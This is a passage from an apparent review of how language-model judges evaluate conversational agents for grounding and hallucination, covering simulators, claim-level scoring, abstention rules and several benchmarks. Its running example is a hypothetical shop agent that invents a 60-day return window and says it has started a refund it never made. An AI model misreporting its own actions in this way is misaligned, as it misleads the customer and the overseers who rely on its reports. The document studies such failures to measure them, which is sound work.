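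The researchers report that these judges agree with human experts more than 90% of the time, and the abstract of Chuang and colleagues' conference version of July 2026 repeats the figure. The appendix is less flattering. Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and the reported agreement between both experts and the judge was 94.7% for each kind of simulator hallucination but only 82.7% for goal completion, which is the verdict on the agent. The three figures average 90.7%, and this may be where "more than 90%" comes from. (None of them is a possible share of 50 conversations. They would fit an average over the 150 pairs that three raters form on 50 items, in which case full three-way agreement would be lower.)

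*SOTOPIA-TOM* gives the judge the fullest record of who knew what. In one of its 160 scenarios, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. The personnel officer knows that one employee is on protected leave and must not reveal it. Participants can post to everyone or send private messages, and the software builds a separate view of the conversation for each of them. *SOTOPIA-TOM* extends an environment that was designed for two participants and showed both the same observations. With a third participant, that design would have exposed private messages.

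If the finance officer mentions the protected leave, the judge can trace whether the personnel officer leaked it, and through which channel, using its table of who owns each fact and the note of who could see each message. Two of the paper's authors reviewed the judge's decisions on 30 transcripts. They found 94.7% correct and agreed with each other on 95.8%. Checking existing decisions is easier than labelling transcripts from scratch and may raise agreement.

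A similar table for order 118 needs only four rows.

| Fact | Where it was | Did the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on 3 March | Order record | Yes, through its lookup |
| 30-day return window | Policy | No, but it could have opened the policy |
| Refunds arrive in three business days | Policy | No, but it could have opened the policy |
| No refund under way | Order record and tool record | Its own calls did not include a refund |

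The last column matters for judging the agent's conduct. The judge might excuse the agent that copied an outdated returns page, since that was the only information it could get. Here, nothing in the scenario kept the policy from the agent, so the judge need not excuse it on those grounds.

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed account of who sees what, with a table showing which of five roles can see each of eight kinds of information and reasons for several of the entries. The agent sees the simulated user's age and gender and a recap of the previous session, but not her personality or list of secrets. The researchers instruct the agent to behave well, neutrally or tactlessly in different runs. The simulated user cannot see this instruction, because it might otherwise act out the difference the researchers expect to find.

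The judge in this design may see too much, because it receives the inventory with each item labeled by depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the judge reports premature disclosure, it is only checking whether the user kept to those labels, not independently assessing how deep the disclosure was.

Liu and colleagues also found a problem with letting one judge rate both parties. In recorded conversations with real people, a single judging call rated the agent's behaviour and the user's disclosures. Users appeared to reach greater depth when the agent earned trust more often, with a regression coefficient of 0.49. When the researchers rated each party in a separate call with no shared context, the coefficient fell to 0.15 and its confidence interval included zero. A separate rating of whole sessions gave 0.018. They conclude that most of the association came from the shared method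 of measurement. When a judge evaluates conversational agents, its rating of one side could likewise influence its rating of the other.

### Clinics, audits and judges that take part

Medical simulations assign roles similarly. CRAFT-MD, a framework for testing how well models take a patient's history and reach a diagnosis, uses one language model to play the patient and another to grade the tested model's diagnosis. AgentClinic, a simulated clinic from 2024, adds a component that returns the results of examinations and tests. The model playing the patient is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis, and the model playing the doctor has to ask questions and order tests. The grader's evidence matters here too, because a grader that only compares the final diagnosis with the correct one will pass a doctor that guesses right without ordering the decisive test, just as it would pass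 an agent that correctly guesses a return window.

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, combines roles that the other designs separate. An auditor model receives a short description of behaviour to probe, then plays the user and also makes up the results of the target model's tool calls. A separate judge scores the transcript. Testers can try out many situations quickly because nobody has to write a database first, but the model playing the user also controls the records the target looks up. This arrangement is reasonable for drawing out misconduct, which is Petri's purpose. It suits a test of grounding less well, unless the auditor's instructions fix the relevant facts before the conversation begins.

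*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the judge inside the simulation, where it plays a family member in a household of five characters. The judge can inspect the other characters' roles, relationships and memories but can't alter them directly, and it creates the situations it assesses, such as a quarrel or a request for help. The researchers compared it with two judges that worked from recorded sessions, one that read the record once and one that could search it.

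Across 32 criteria, the judge inside the household matched human labels 70% of the time, compared with 33% for the judge that read the record and 40% for the one that searched it. On conflicts, the figures were 96%, 17% and 17%. "Insufficient evidence" counted as a mismatch, and the two judges outside the simulation reached a clear verdict on only 56% and 54% of evaluations, while the judge inside did so on 92%. Much of the gap therefore arose because the relevant situation never came up in the recorded sessions, so more information about those sessions would not have helped.

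With the same approach, a judge playing the customer could ask the agent that handled order 118 where the 60 days came from, and check whether the agent then opened the policy. But the judge would already have the answer, and a question like "Are you sure it isn't 30?" would reveal it to the agent.

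## How a judge turns a transcript into a verdict

The agent's message about order 118 made four claims, about the delivery date, the return window, the refund and how long it would take to arrive. Some were right and some were wrong, which a single label for the whole message would hide. Many judges therefore split a reply into separate claims, look for evidence on each, label each one, and combine the labels into a score.

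### Splitting the reply

*VISTA Score* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for judging conversations called Verification In Sequential Turn-based Assessment. (A user-simulation toolkit also called VISTA is a separate project.) The judge splits each turn into claims, using the earlier turns as context. Its instructions are to replace pronouns with names and to list presuppositions as separate claims. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it should extract that embroidery is a needlework technique and that the speaker didn't know this. Lewis and colleagues found that splitting the turn into sentences first made the judge miss many implied claims.

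The wording of a claim can decide the verdict. "The money will arrive in three business days" is true as a statement about how long the shop's refunds take, because the policy gives the same figure. It is false as a prediction about this customer's money, because nobody has started a refund. The first reading is better for scoring, since the second counts the missing refund twice. A judge that lists implied claims might also add a fifth, the false claim that the customer is still in time to return the shoes.

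### Evidence and labels

In VISTA, the judge next compares each claim with a reference text for that turn and a running list of claims from earlier turns. It marks a claim as verified only if this material directly supports it, and sorts the rest into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (opinions and personal experiences), and abstention (refusals to answer and expressions of uncertainty). FActScore, an earlier method that also splits text into claims, treats all four groups as errors. It would penalize a shop's agent as much for saying "I hope the next pair fits better" as for inventing a policy.

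Which label the judge can give depends on what it has been given to read. For order 118, the material looks like this.

| Claim | Grounded? | True? | What settles grounding | What settles truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shoes arrived on 3 March | Yes | Yes | Tool record: the lookup returned this date | Order record |
| The return window is 60 days | No | No | Agent's instructions and tool record: no source for the figure | Returns policy: 30 days |
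| The agent has started the refund | No | No | Tool record: no refund call | Order record and tool record: no refund |
| Refunds arrive in three business days | No | Yes | Agent's instructions and tool record: no source for the figure | Returns policy |

One claim in four is grounded and two in four are correct.

A judge that has the tool record but not the policy can mark the delivery date as supported and the refund as contradicted, but it can only mark the two claims about policy as lacking evidence. A judge that has all the material should give each claim two labels, one for grounding and one for truth, because "supported" alone doesn't show whether the agent had the supporting evidence.

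### The groundedness score

The usual way to combine the labels is a ratio:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims.

Rivera's *Evidence and relevance checks for Rasa agent replies* describes how this works in Rasa, a software package for building conversational agents. The developer supplies a reference text and a minimum score. The judge splits the answer into statements and marks each as supported or unsupported, and the score is the fraction supported. Rivera points out that the judge also decides how many statements there are. An answer with two statements can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, so a minimum score of 0.8 requires both to be supported. On order 118, a judge that added the implied fifth claim would lower the score from 1/4 to 1/5 for the same reply.

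The reference text also determines what the score measures. In Rasa's check, the developer writes the correct policy into the reference, whether or not the agent opened that policy. If the reference for order 118 contained the order record and the policy, the three-day claim would count as supported and the score would be 2/4. That score would measure correctness, although the tool would label it groundedness.

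A ratio also weights every claim equally. If the agent had stated nine accurate details of the order before inventing the refund, it would have scored 0.9, but the customer would still not have her money. The ratio doesn't measure omissions either, such as the agent's failure to say that the return window had closed.

The score can change a great deal depending on whether it counts abstentions and out-of-scope claims, such as opinions. Three annotators labelled 888 claims for Lewis and colleagues and found 418 verifiable, 213 lacking evidence, 8 contradicted, 227 out of scope and 22 abstentions. Dividing the verifiable claims by all claims gives 418/888, or 0.47. Excluding out-of-scope claims and abstentions raises the score to 418/639, or 0.65.

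Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, tries to improve the ratio by giving different kinds of evidence different standing. GSAR is meant for groups of agents that investigate faults in computer systems. A claim that matches a tool's output has a weight of 1, a claim based on the absence of evidence 0.7, and an inference or a piece of general knowledge 0.6. The judge sorts the claims into grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), the last for alternative explanations that conflict with nothing else. If W is the total weight of a group, the score is

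S = [W(G) + W(K)] / [W(G) + W(U) + ρ·W(X) + W(K)],

with ρ set to 0.5 by default. A report passes at 0.80 or above. Between 0.65 and 0.80 the system rewrites it from the same evidence, and below 0.65 it investigates again. Kamelhar's worked example is a report on an overloaded machine, with two observed facts (weights 1 and 0.95), an alternative explanation (0.85), an unsupported inference (0.6) and a contradicted one (0.6). The score is 2.80/3.70, or about 0.757, so the system rewrites the report.

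Contradicted claims lower the score less than ungrounded ones do, because ρ halves their weight in the denominator. On order 118, suppose the delivery date has a weight of 1 and the other three claims have 0.6 each. A judge with the tool record but no policy would treat the refund as contradicted and the two policy claims as ungrounded, for a score of 1 / (1 + 1.2 + 0.3) = 0.40. If the judge then received the policy, it would move the 60-day claim to the contradicted group, and the score would rise to 1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.6), or about 0.45. Kamelhar wanted contradictions always to count for something, which any ρ above zero achieves, but a shop would presumably want a false claim about its policy to lower the score more than an ungrounded one.

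Kamelhar's tests also show that averaging can let many faulty summaries pass. A language model wrote short summaries for 200 claims from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. Its instructions were to include in each summary at least one confident statement that went beyond the evidence, so every summary was faulty if the model followed them. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 135 of the 200 passed, and with Claude Opus 4.7, 24 did.

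In a separate test on 200 single claims, with Opus 4.7 as the judge, 100 passed, but only 18 passed when the complementary group did not count in their favour. Kamelhar presents this as an argument for including the complementary group. But the judge had put 44% of the claims that FEVER labels as having not enough information into that group, so the higher pass rate is not clearly an improvement.

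Kamelhar had Opus 4.7, rather than people, check GSAR's output by grading samples of 50 that GPT-5.4 had judged. The grades correlated with GSAR's score at 0.53 on single claims and at −0.24 on the deliberately faulty summaries (confidence interval −0.49 to 0.02). Kamelhar attributes the second result partly to GPT-5.4 often counting statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries with invented claims elsewhere. The experiments show that the weights change the score, but they don't show that the weighted score is a better measure of whether a report is faithful. Until someone shows that it is, it seems safer to keep the individual labels and flag any reply with a contradicted claim, whatever its average.

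### Hedging and abstention

A judge should also record how firmly the agent stated each claim, since a hedged error such as "it may be 60 days, but please check" differs from a confident one. The plain ratio doesn't measure this, and it can give an honest "I don't know" a score of zero because the reply contains no supported claim. Rivera addresses this with a test question that the source doesn't cover and a reference text that describes the proper refusal. An agent that refuses then scores well, and one that answers from general knowledge scores badly.

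Abstaining isn't always right, though. The assistant that said it couldn't determine the cost of a second floor had a price range in its retrieved passages. On order 118, "I don't know the return window" would have been honest, but the agent could have opened the policy. The judge needs to record both whether the agent abstained and whether it could have found the answer.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that makes abstaining worthwhile when the agent is unsure. The test sets a confidence threshold t and awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

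p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An agent that is 60% likely to be right should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 90% it should expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. At exactly 75% the two options are equal.

Scoring each claim about order 118 with this rule gives 2 points for the true claims and subtracts 6 for the false ones, for a total of −4. An agent that gave the delivery date and said it would have to check the rest would have scored 1. Because the rule rewards correctness, the lucky three-day guess still earns a full point, so the rule discourages such guesses only on average.

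Hedged answers are also hard to score under the rule. A judge using VISTA's labels would count "possibly 60 days" as an abstention because it expresses uncertainty. If every hedged answer scored zero, an agent could avoid all penalties by adding "possibly" to whatever it made up. A judge could instead treat a hedged figure as an answer, but it would then penalize honest doubt as heavily as a bluff. Scoring hedges properly would require a stated probability, which agents rarely give customers.

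In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend the proposal by suggesting that the question itself state the scoring rule, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They note that the right penalty depends on the subject, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so a model that answered nothing would have scored higher.

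### How often the labels are right

Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on 500 conversations from each of four human-labeled collections, with each of eight language models as the judge. They compared it with FActScore and with a judge that assessed the whole turn in one step. To match the original labels, they flagged a turn if any claim in it, even an opinion, was unverified. With GPT-5 as the judge, the accuracies were as follows.

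| Collection | VISTA | FActScore | Whole-turn judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 87.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| FaithDial | 79.5% | 67.0% | 64.7% |
| FADE | 63.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| AIS | 60.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% |

For GPT-5, the differences on AIS were not statistically significant. Small models gained more from VISTA. On FaithDial, Mistral-7B scored 46.4% as a whole-turn judge and 72.0% with VISTA, perhaps because it had only one task at a time. Llama-70B was an exception, scoring slightly higher as a whole-turn judge on two of the four datasets.

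These are plain accuracies, not balanced ones. The three annotators also relabelled 227 turns from the four collections and found 189 unverifiable, so a judge that flagged every turn would have been right 83% of the time. VISTA reached 92.5% with GPT-5 but only 79.7% with Llama-70B. The relabelling changed the verdict on 26% of the turns, mostly because unverifiable content had originally been marked as acceptable. Some of the low scores on AIS and FADE may therefore come from bad labels.

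GPT-5 chose the correct label, out of five, for 81.5% of individual claims. The annotators agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.832). But only 8 of the 888 claims were contradicted, so the study provides very little evidence about how reliably the judge applies the "contradicted" label, which matters most to a misled customer.

The test also provides little evidence that VISTA's running list of earlier claims helps. When Lewis and colleagues removed the list, accuracy on FaithDial with DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 81.7%. It fell to 77.2% when they removed the earlier conversation, and to 70.2% when they removed the worked examples from the instructions. The earlier turns seem to help mainly by showing what a reply refers to. One reply credited "the EDM-pop duo" with a hit song, and a judge can check that only after reading the earlier mention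 of The Chainsmokers. Lewis and colleagues suspect that the test understated the list's value, because the original annotators checked replies only against the document.

In those collections, every turn came with its reference material, but Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a judge that has to find the evidence itself. Their benchmark, published in February, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the instructions require the model under test to cite sources for its claims.

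For the three subjects other than programming, the judge extracts claims with their citations and searches the web in up to five rounds. It can open whole web pages and PDFs, and the system selects about 1,500 words of relevant text from them. The judge then checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A failure on either check counts as a hallucination. One example fails only the second check. A model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

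The table gives hallucination rates for some of the tested models.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
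| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The averages combine two units. The programming figure is the share of responses with at least one invented package, import or function call, and the others are shares of claims. Web search halved the average for Opus 4.5 but didn't help it with programming. On research questions, search reduced citations of sources that don't exist or whose details are wrong from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Claims that went beyond their source remained common, at 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

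The benchmark measures whether a reader could confirm a claim from the source the model named. A true claim that cites the wrong paper therefore counts as a hallucination, so these figures are not rates of false statements. The measure is close to grounding but not the same, because a model without web search cites from memory and could pass by recalling a citation correctly, without opening the document in the conversation.

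To check the judge, two postgraduates labelled about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of verdicts about whether the source was real and 92.5% of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% and 87.9%. SAFE, an older judge that reads only the snippets from search results, matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%, so reading the full text seems to help most with judging whether a source supports the claim. The sample is small and covers only one subject. The judge disagreed with the consensus on about one in eight verdicts about support. The gap between 30% and 60% for Opus 4.5 is far too large for judge errors to explain, but the gap of about two points between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could easily be noise.

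The most recent models in Fan and colleagues' results are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *HalluWorld* (2026), a different benchmark, includes successors to both. On its hardest settings, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 17.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8%, both in their thinking modes. An older model, o3, had the lowest rate on the same settings, 15.5%. These rates are lower than those in HalluHard, but they are not evidence of progress since then, because HalluWorld checks answers against controlled reference worlds and doesn't score citations to real documents.

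## How much a judge gains from seeing the evidence

Lewis and colleagues gave their judges the reference material for every turn, so their results show how well a judge performs with evidence but not how much the evidence helps. Measuring that requires running the same judge on the same items with and without the evidence. Kumar and colleagues did this on public datasets of model outputs in which people had already marked the errors.

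### One judge, two inputs

In what follows, y is the output under review and w is the material it had to respect. For a news summary, w is the article. For the order-118 conversation, w would be the shop's records, the returns policy and the tool record. The blind judge computes J(y, ∅) and the informed judge computes J(y, w). Both judges are the same model with the same sampling settings and list of error types, and their prompts are identical except for the block that contains w. A consistent difference between their reports must therefore come from w.

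The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every item three times. Kumar and colleagues counted any error that its free-text complaints raised in at least one reading, and took the majority when it returned a label. Counting every complaint raises both recall and false alarms. It adds more false alarms for the blind judge, which makes more unfounded complaints to begin with. Kumar and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of seeing the evidence.

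The blind judge sometimes had more than the output. On HaluEval, it also saw the question or the earlier part of the dialogue.

### Large gains and small ones

The table gives the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on five sets of items.

| Items | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against a document (LLM-AggreFact) | 0.575 | 0.795 |
| News summaries (FRANK) | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to questions (HaluEval) | 0.645 | 0.852 |
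| Dialogue replies (HaluEval) | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents (HaluEval) | 0.689 | 0.700 |

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven smaller collections, and Kumar and colleagues took 100 claims from each, half of them supported by their document. Without the document, a more expensive judge did little better than a cheap one on these 1,100 claims. With the document, the three judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so the lowest score with it was almost 0.19 above the highest score without it (0.587). The document helped on all eleven collections. It reduced the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%, which implies that the share of unsupported claims the judge caught rose from about 58% to 74%.

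On RAGTruth, the judge also had to locate each error by quoting it. RAGTruth's published scoring rule compares the characters the judge quotes with those the annotators marked. It gives an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a judge needs both to be high to score well. The sample had 250 answers with marked errors and 50 without.

| Judge | Blind F1 | Informed F1 |
|---|---|---|
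| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The blind judges scored badly because they flagged most of the text, whether or not it was wrong. They flagged 69 to 75% of the text that annotators had marked as wrong and 73 to 80% of the text in answers without errors, which is no better than flagging at random. Informed judges flagged 25 to 57% of the text in answers without errors. The choice of model made little difference to the blind scores but considerably more to the informed ones, so on this task a better judge was worth paying for when it had the source.

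The absolute scores depend on how the judge reports errors, but the order stayed the same in a second round that asked for verbatim quotes in a separate field. In that round, the informed Gemini judge scored 0.553, and Opus with the question but not the source scored 0.343.

The evidence can also help a judge by reducing false alarms, even when the judge catches no more errors. FRANK labels each sentence of a news summary as faulty or correct. Without the article, the judge caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it also caught fewer of the faulty ones (84%).

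The confidence intervals for the gains on HaluEval's dialogues and long-document summaries both include zero, so there may be no gain on either. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use material that long. But when they gave it only the most relevant parts of the documents, its balanced accuracy on the summaries went from 0.692 to 0.680, which doesn't fit that explanation well. This result is uncertain, because the interval was wide and the selection may have missed the parts that mattered. They did not run a similar test on dialogue.

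Even the large gain on HaluEval's questions depends partly on the choice of baseline. The blind judge in the table saw the question as well as the answers. It reached 0.790 when it saw only the answers, and the judge with evidence scored only about 0.06 higher than that.

To find out when evidence helps, Kumar and colleagues took 49 categories of error from four of the datasets and, before scoring, coded whether the proof of each error lies in the output or outside it. Where the proof lay entirely outside the output, the evidence raised recall by 0.21 on average. For example, on IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, the judge caught 37.5% of violations without the instruction and 77.9% with it. Where the proof lay entirely in the output, the evidence lowered recall by 0.10. This happened mostly with translations from English into German and Russian, where adding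 the English original lowered recall by 7 and 11 points respectively. The researchers suspect that the original drew the judge's attention to whether the meaning had carried over, in languages that it handles less well. The overall correlation between the location of the proof and the gain was 0.646, but without those two language pairs it falls to 0.578, below the researchers' own threshold of 0.6.

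Evidence should help a judge most with claims like the agent's four about order 118, because the judge can't tell from the message alone whether they are true.

### Deciding whether a complaint matches an error

On a larger RAGTruth sample of 400 answers with 562 marked errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 366 errors without the source and 514 with it, about 40% more. It found 173 errors only with the source and 25 only without it. If the source made no difference, those 198 errors should have split about evenly. A split this uneven is very unlikely to arise by chance under McNemar's test, which compares these two counts.

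The result depends, however, on how the researchers match complaints to marked errors. Under the strict rule, an error counts as found if the text quoted in the complaint overlaps the marked text. Under the generous rule, which produced the figures above, it counts as found if a small language model classifies the complaint as identifying the error. The gain disappears under the strict rule, with the blind judge finding 95% of the errors and the informed judge 92%.

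Suppose a blind judge quotes the agent's whole message about order 118 and complains that three business days is too fast for a refund. The quotation includes the false 60-day claim, so the strict rule would count that error as found even though the complaint is about something else. The generous rule should not count it. Blind judges quote so much that the strict rule overstates what they find.

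The generous rule also has a weakness, because it relies on another language model to decide whether a complaint matches an error. The two rules gave the same result on 94% of errors for the informed judge but only 70% for the blind one, and Kumar and colleagues concede that this difference favours their result. They later tested the matching model by pairing complaints with errors from unrelated answers, and it wrongly accepted 3 of 300 pairs. A second model made the same decision on 92% of the blind judge's complaints and 96% of the informed judge's, but no person has read any of these decisions.

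The researchers therefore don't rely on the 40%. The LLM-AggreFact results and the F1 scores are better evidence because they don't require a matching model. The FRANK figures do require one, and the second model was much stricter there, but by a similar amount for both judges. So FRANK's recall figures are probably too high, but the comparison between blind and informed judges is less affected.

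### How much of the source, and in what form

A policy manual or tool record can be very long, so it matters whether the judge needs all of it. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 166 RAGTruth answers using the same source in different forms. The model also received the question and a list of requirements defining what counts as an error.

| What the judge received | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
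|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The source without those sentences | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many |
| The whole source, numbered, with a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A written-out graph linking claims to evidence | 97.9% | 18.39 |

The three nearest sentences per claim made up 11% of the source and preserved 98% of the recall. That sounds impressive, but the judge kept 94% of its recall even when it received everything *except* those sentences. The false alarms are more informative. Without the relevant sentences, the judge found no support for many sound claims and flagged them. With only those sentences, false alarms rose by just 11%. (They still rose, and the researchers had predicted that they wouldn't.)

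A short extract would be enough to check the 60-day claim, because the sentence in the shop's records closest to that claim is the policy's line on returns. It would be less suitable for checking whether the agent had started the refund. The tool record has no entry for a call the agent didn't make, so the judge has to see the complete list of calls to notice that the refund call is missing.

Giving the judge too much did less damage. When the researchers mixed the source with ten irrelevant documents, recall on a different RAGTruth sample fell from 92.3% to 87.3%.

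Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint reduced false alarms by about 14% with almost no loss of recall. The citations also give a human reviewer something to check. Other ways of preparing the evidence made the results worse. The written-out graph increased false alarms more than fivefold. Asking the judge to restate the source before grading lowered its balanced accuracy on HaluEval's summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

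The list of requirements had a different effect from the source. Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of the question, the source and the requirements, and averaged each one's effect over every order in which they could be added (the Shapley value). The source accounted for the whole gain in recall, about 32 points, and the requirements removed the most false alarms, 3.59 per error-free answer. The question improved neither recall nor the false alarm count. This analysis was post hoc, because the prediction they had written down included a fourth factor, the type of checker, and that prediction failed.

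### A smaller checker

That other type of checker was an entailment model, which only scores whether one text follows from another. Kumar and colleagues used one to compare the claims in an answer with sentences in the source, and assembled the scores into a graph of which sentences support or conflict with which claims. A program then searched the graph for patterns that indicate an error, such as a claim with no support.

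On 390 RAGTruth answers, this checker found 92.7% of the marked errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer. The informed Gemini judge found 91.5% and raised 7.5. Without the graph, the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when the researchers used it to compare pairs of texts directly.

It failed when the output paraphrased its source. On 200 pairs of HaluEval summaries, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated ones and 92% of the correct ones. On LLM-AggreFact it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.621, well below both the informed Gemini judge and the published 0.750 for MiniCheck, a model built for checking facts against documents. This is a serious drawback for conversation. If the agent had told the customer that her time to return the shoes ran out on 2 April, the claim would have followed from the delivery date and the policy without repeating the wording of either.

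### How far to trust these results

The three researchers all work at a company, Hosho, and share their prompts and logs only on request. They stored their predictions in a private repository before the relevant runs, but no outside party recorded the dates, so readers cannot verify the order of events. Some results, including the 40% gain on RAGTruth, were complete before the researchers wrote any predictions, though they then repeated the RAGTruth comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 and again found a large gain.

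The researchers' predictions about the basic comparison did much better than their predictions overall, of which 32 of 81 were met and 50 were in the predicted direction. Every part of the predictions about the three judges on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth's own scoring met its threshold. The failed predictions were mostly about when and why evidence helps. One of them was that informed judges would reach at least 0.80 on HaluEval's dialogues.

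They also used only three judges, two of them from the same price tier, and stopped testing a fourth because it cost too much. The results on the amount and form of evidence come from a single run with one judge on one dataset. It seems safe to conclude that judges check claims much better with the document than without it, but the 11% figure in particular needs replication before anyone designs a system around it.

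### Questions with computed answers

A test with a newer judge gave less encouraging results for retrieved evidence. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which are named after the crystal structure of their light-absorbing layer. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so no person had to decide them. Some answers were a single number from one paper, and others were a median or a trend across many papers.

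The language model Qwen3-14B answered every question in six setups, ranging from no documents to direct queries of the device database. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. Three judges then graded the answers in three conditions: with the computed answer and the permitted tolerance, with the passages and database queries that Qwen3-14B had used, or with only the question and Qwen3-14B's answer. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

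| Judge | Material | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.645 |
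| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.650 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.598 |

Without the answer key, the kappa of Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.982 to 0.557, and the retrieved passages barely helped. Han and colleagues explain that the judge received at most eight passages, about 2,400 words, which is not enough to establish a median across hundreds of papers. Its verdicts on questions about comparisons and trends were close to chance without the key, with a kappa of at most 0.09, compared with at least 0.90 with the key. Even with the passages, Opus also accepted 30% of wrong answers to questions about a single paper, partly because one paper may report several devices and the judge could not tell whether the agent had picked the right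 one.

These labels measure whether an answer is correct, not whether it is grounded, so a judge was marked wrong for accepting a figure faithfully copied from a passage about the wrong device. The results therefore show that the material an agent saw may be far too little to check whether its answer is true, but they don't show that retrieved passages are useless for checking grounding.

The database queries are the closest thing in either study to an agent's tool record. Without them, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that the answering model had derived from the database. It accepted 26.0% when it saw the queries and their results, and 0.8% when it saw the answer key. With the queries, Opus could notice mistakes such as computing a mean instead of a median, but it still rejected 24.2% of the correct answers. An accurate total is poor evidence that the individual verdicts are right,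 because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can offset each other. They happened to do so here, and the judge estimated this setup's accuracy at 52.2% when the true figure was 52.6%.

The study also qualifies the claim by Kumar and colleagues that what a judge sees matters more than which judge it is. This seems to hold when the evidence settles the question, but not when it is merely relevant. With neither the key nor the retrieved material, Opus had a balanced accuracy of 0.791 and Qwen3-14B had 0.566. That gap is larger than the difference the retrieved material made to any judge. With the key, even the smallest judge did better than Opus without it.

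The consequences were worst for the small judges. Without the key, both Qwen models ranked the setup with no documents as the best of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

The data are not public, and all the answers come from one model in one specialised field. Opus also graded most answers in batches from a single setup, so the overall quality of a batch may have influenced its grades. These limitations are unlikely to explain the fall in kappa from 0.982 to 0.557.

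### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Comparisons of judges with and without a text go back at least to 2024, when researchers were studying a different problem, how a weaker model or a person might supervise a stronger model. In the debates that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, set up, two models that had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge that had not read the story then picked one of the two answers. (This is a different task from looking for errors in a conversation.)

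The language-model judge was right 48% of the time when it saw only the question, which is about chance. It was right 76% of the time after reading a debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. People scored 60% without the story and 88% with a debate. With only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, the model scored 54% and people 78%.

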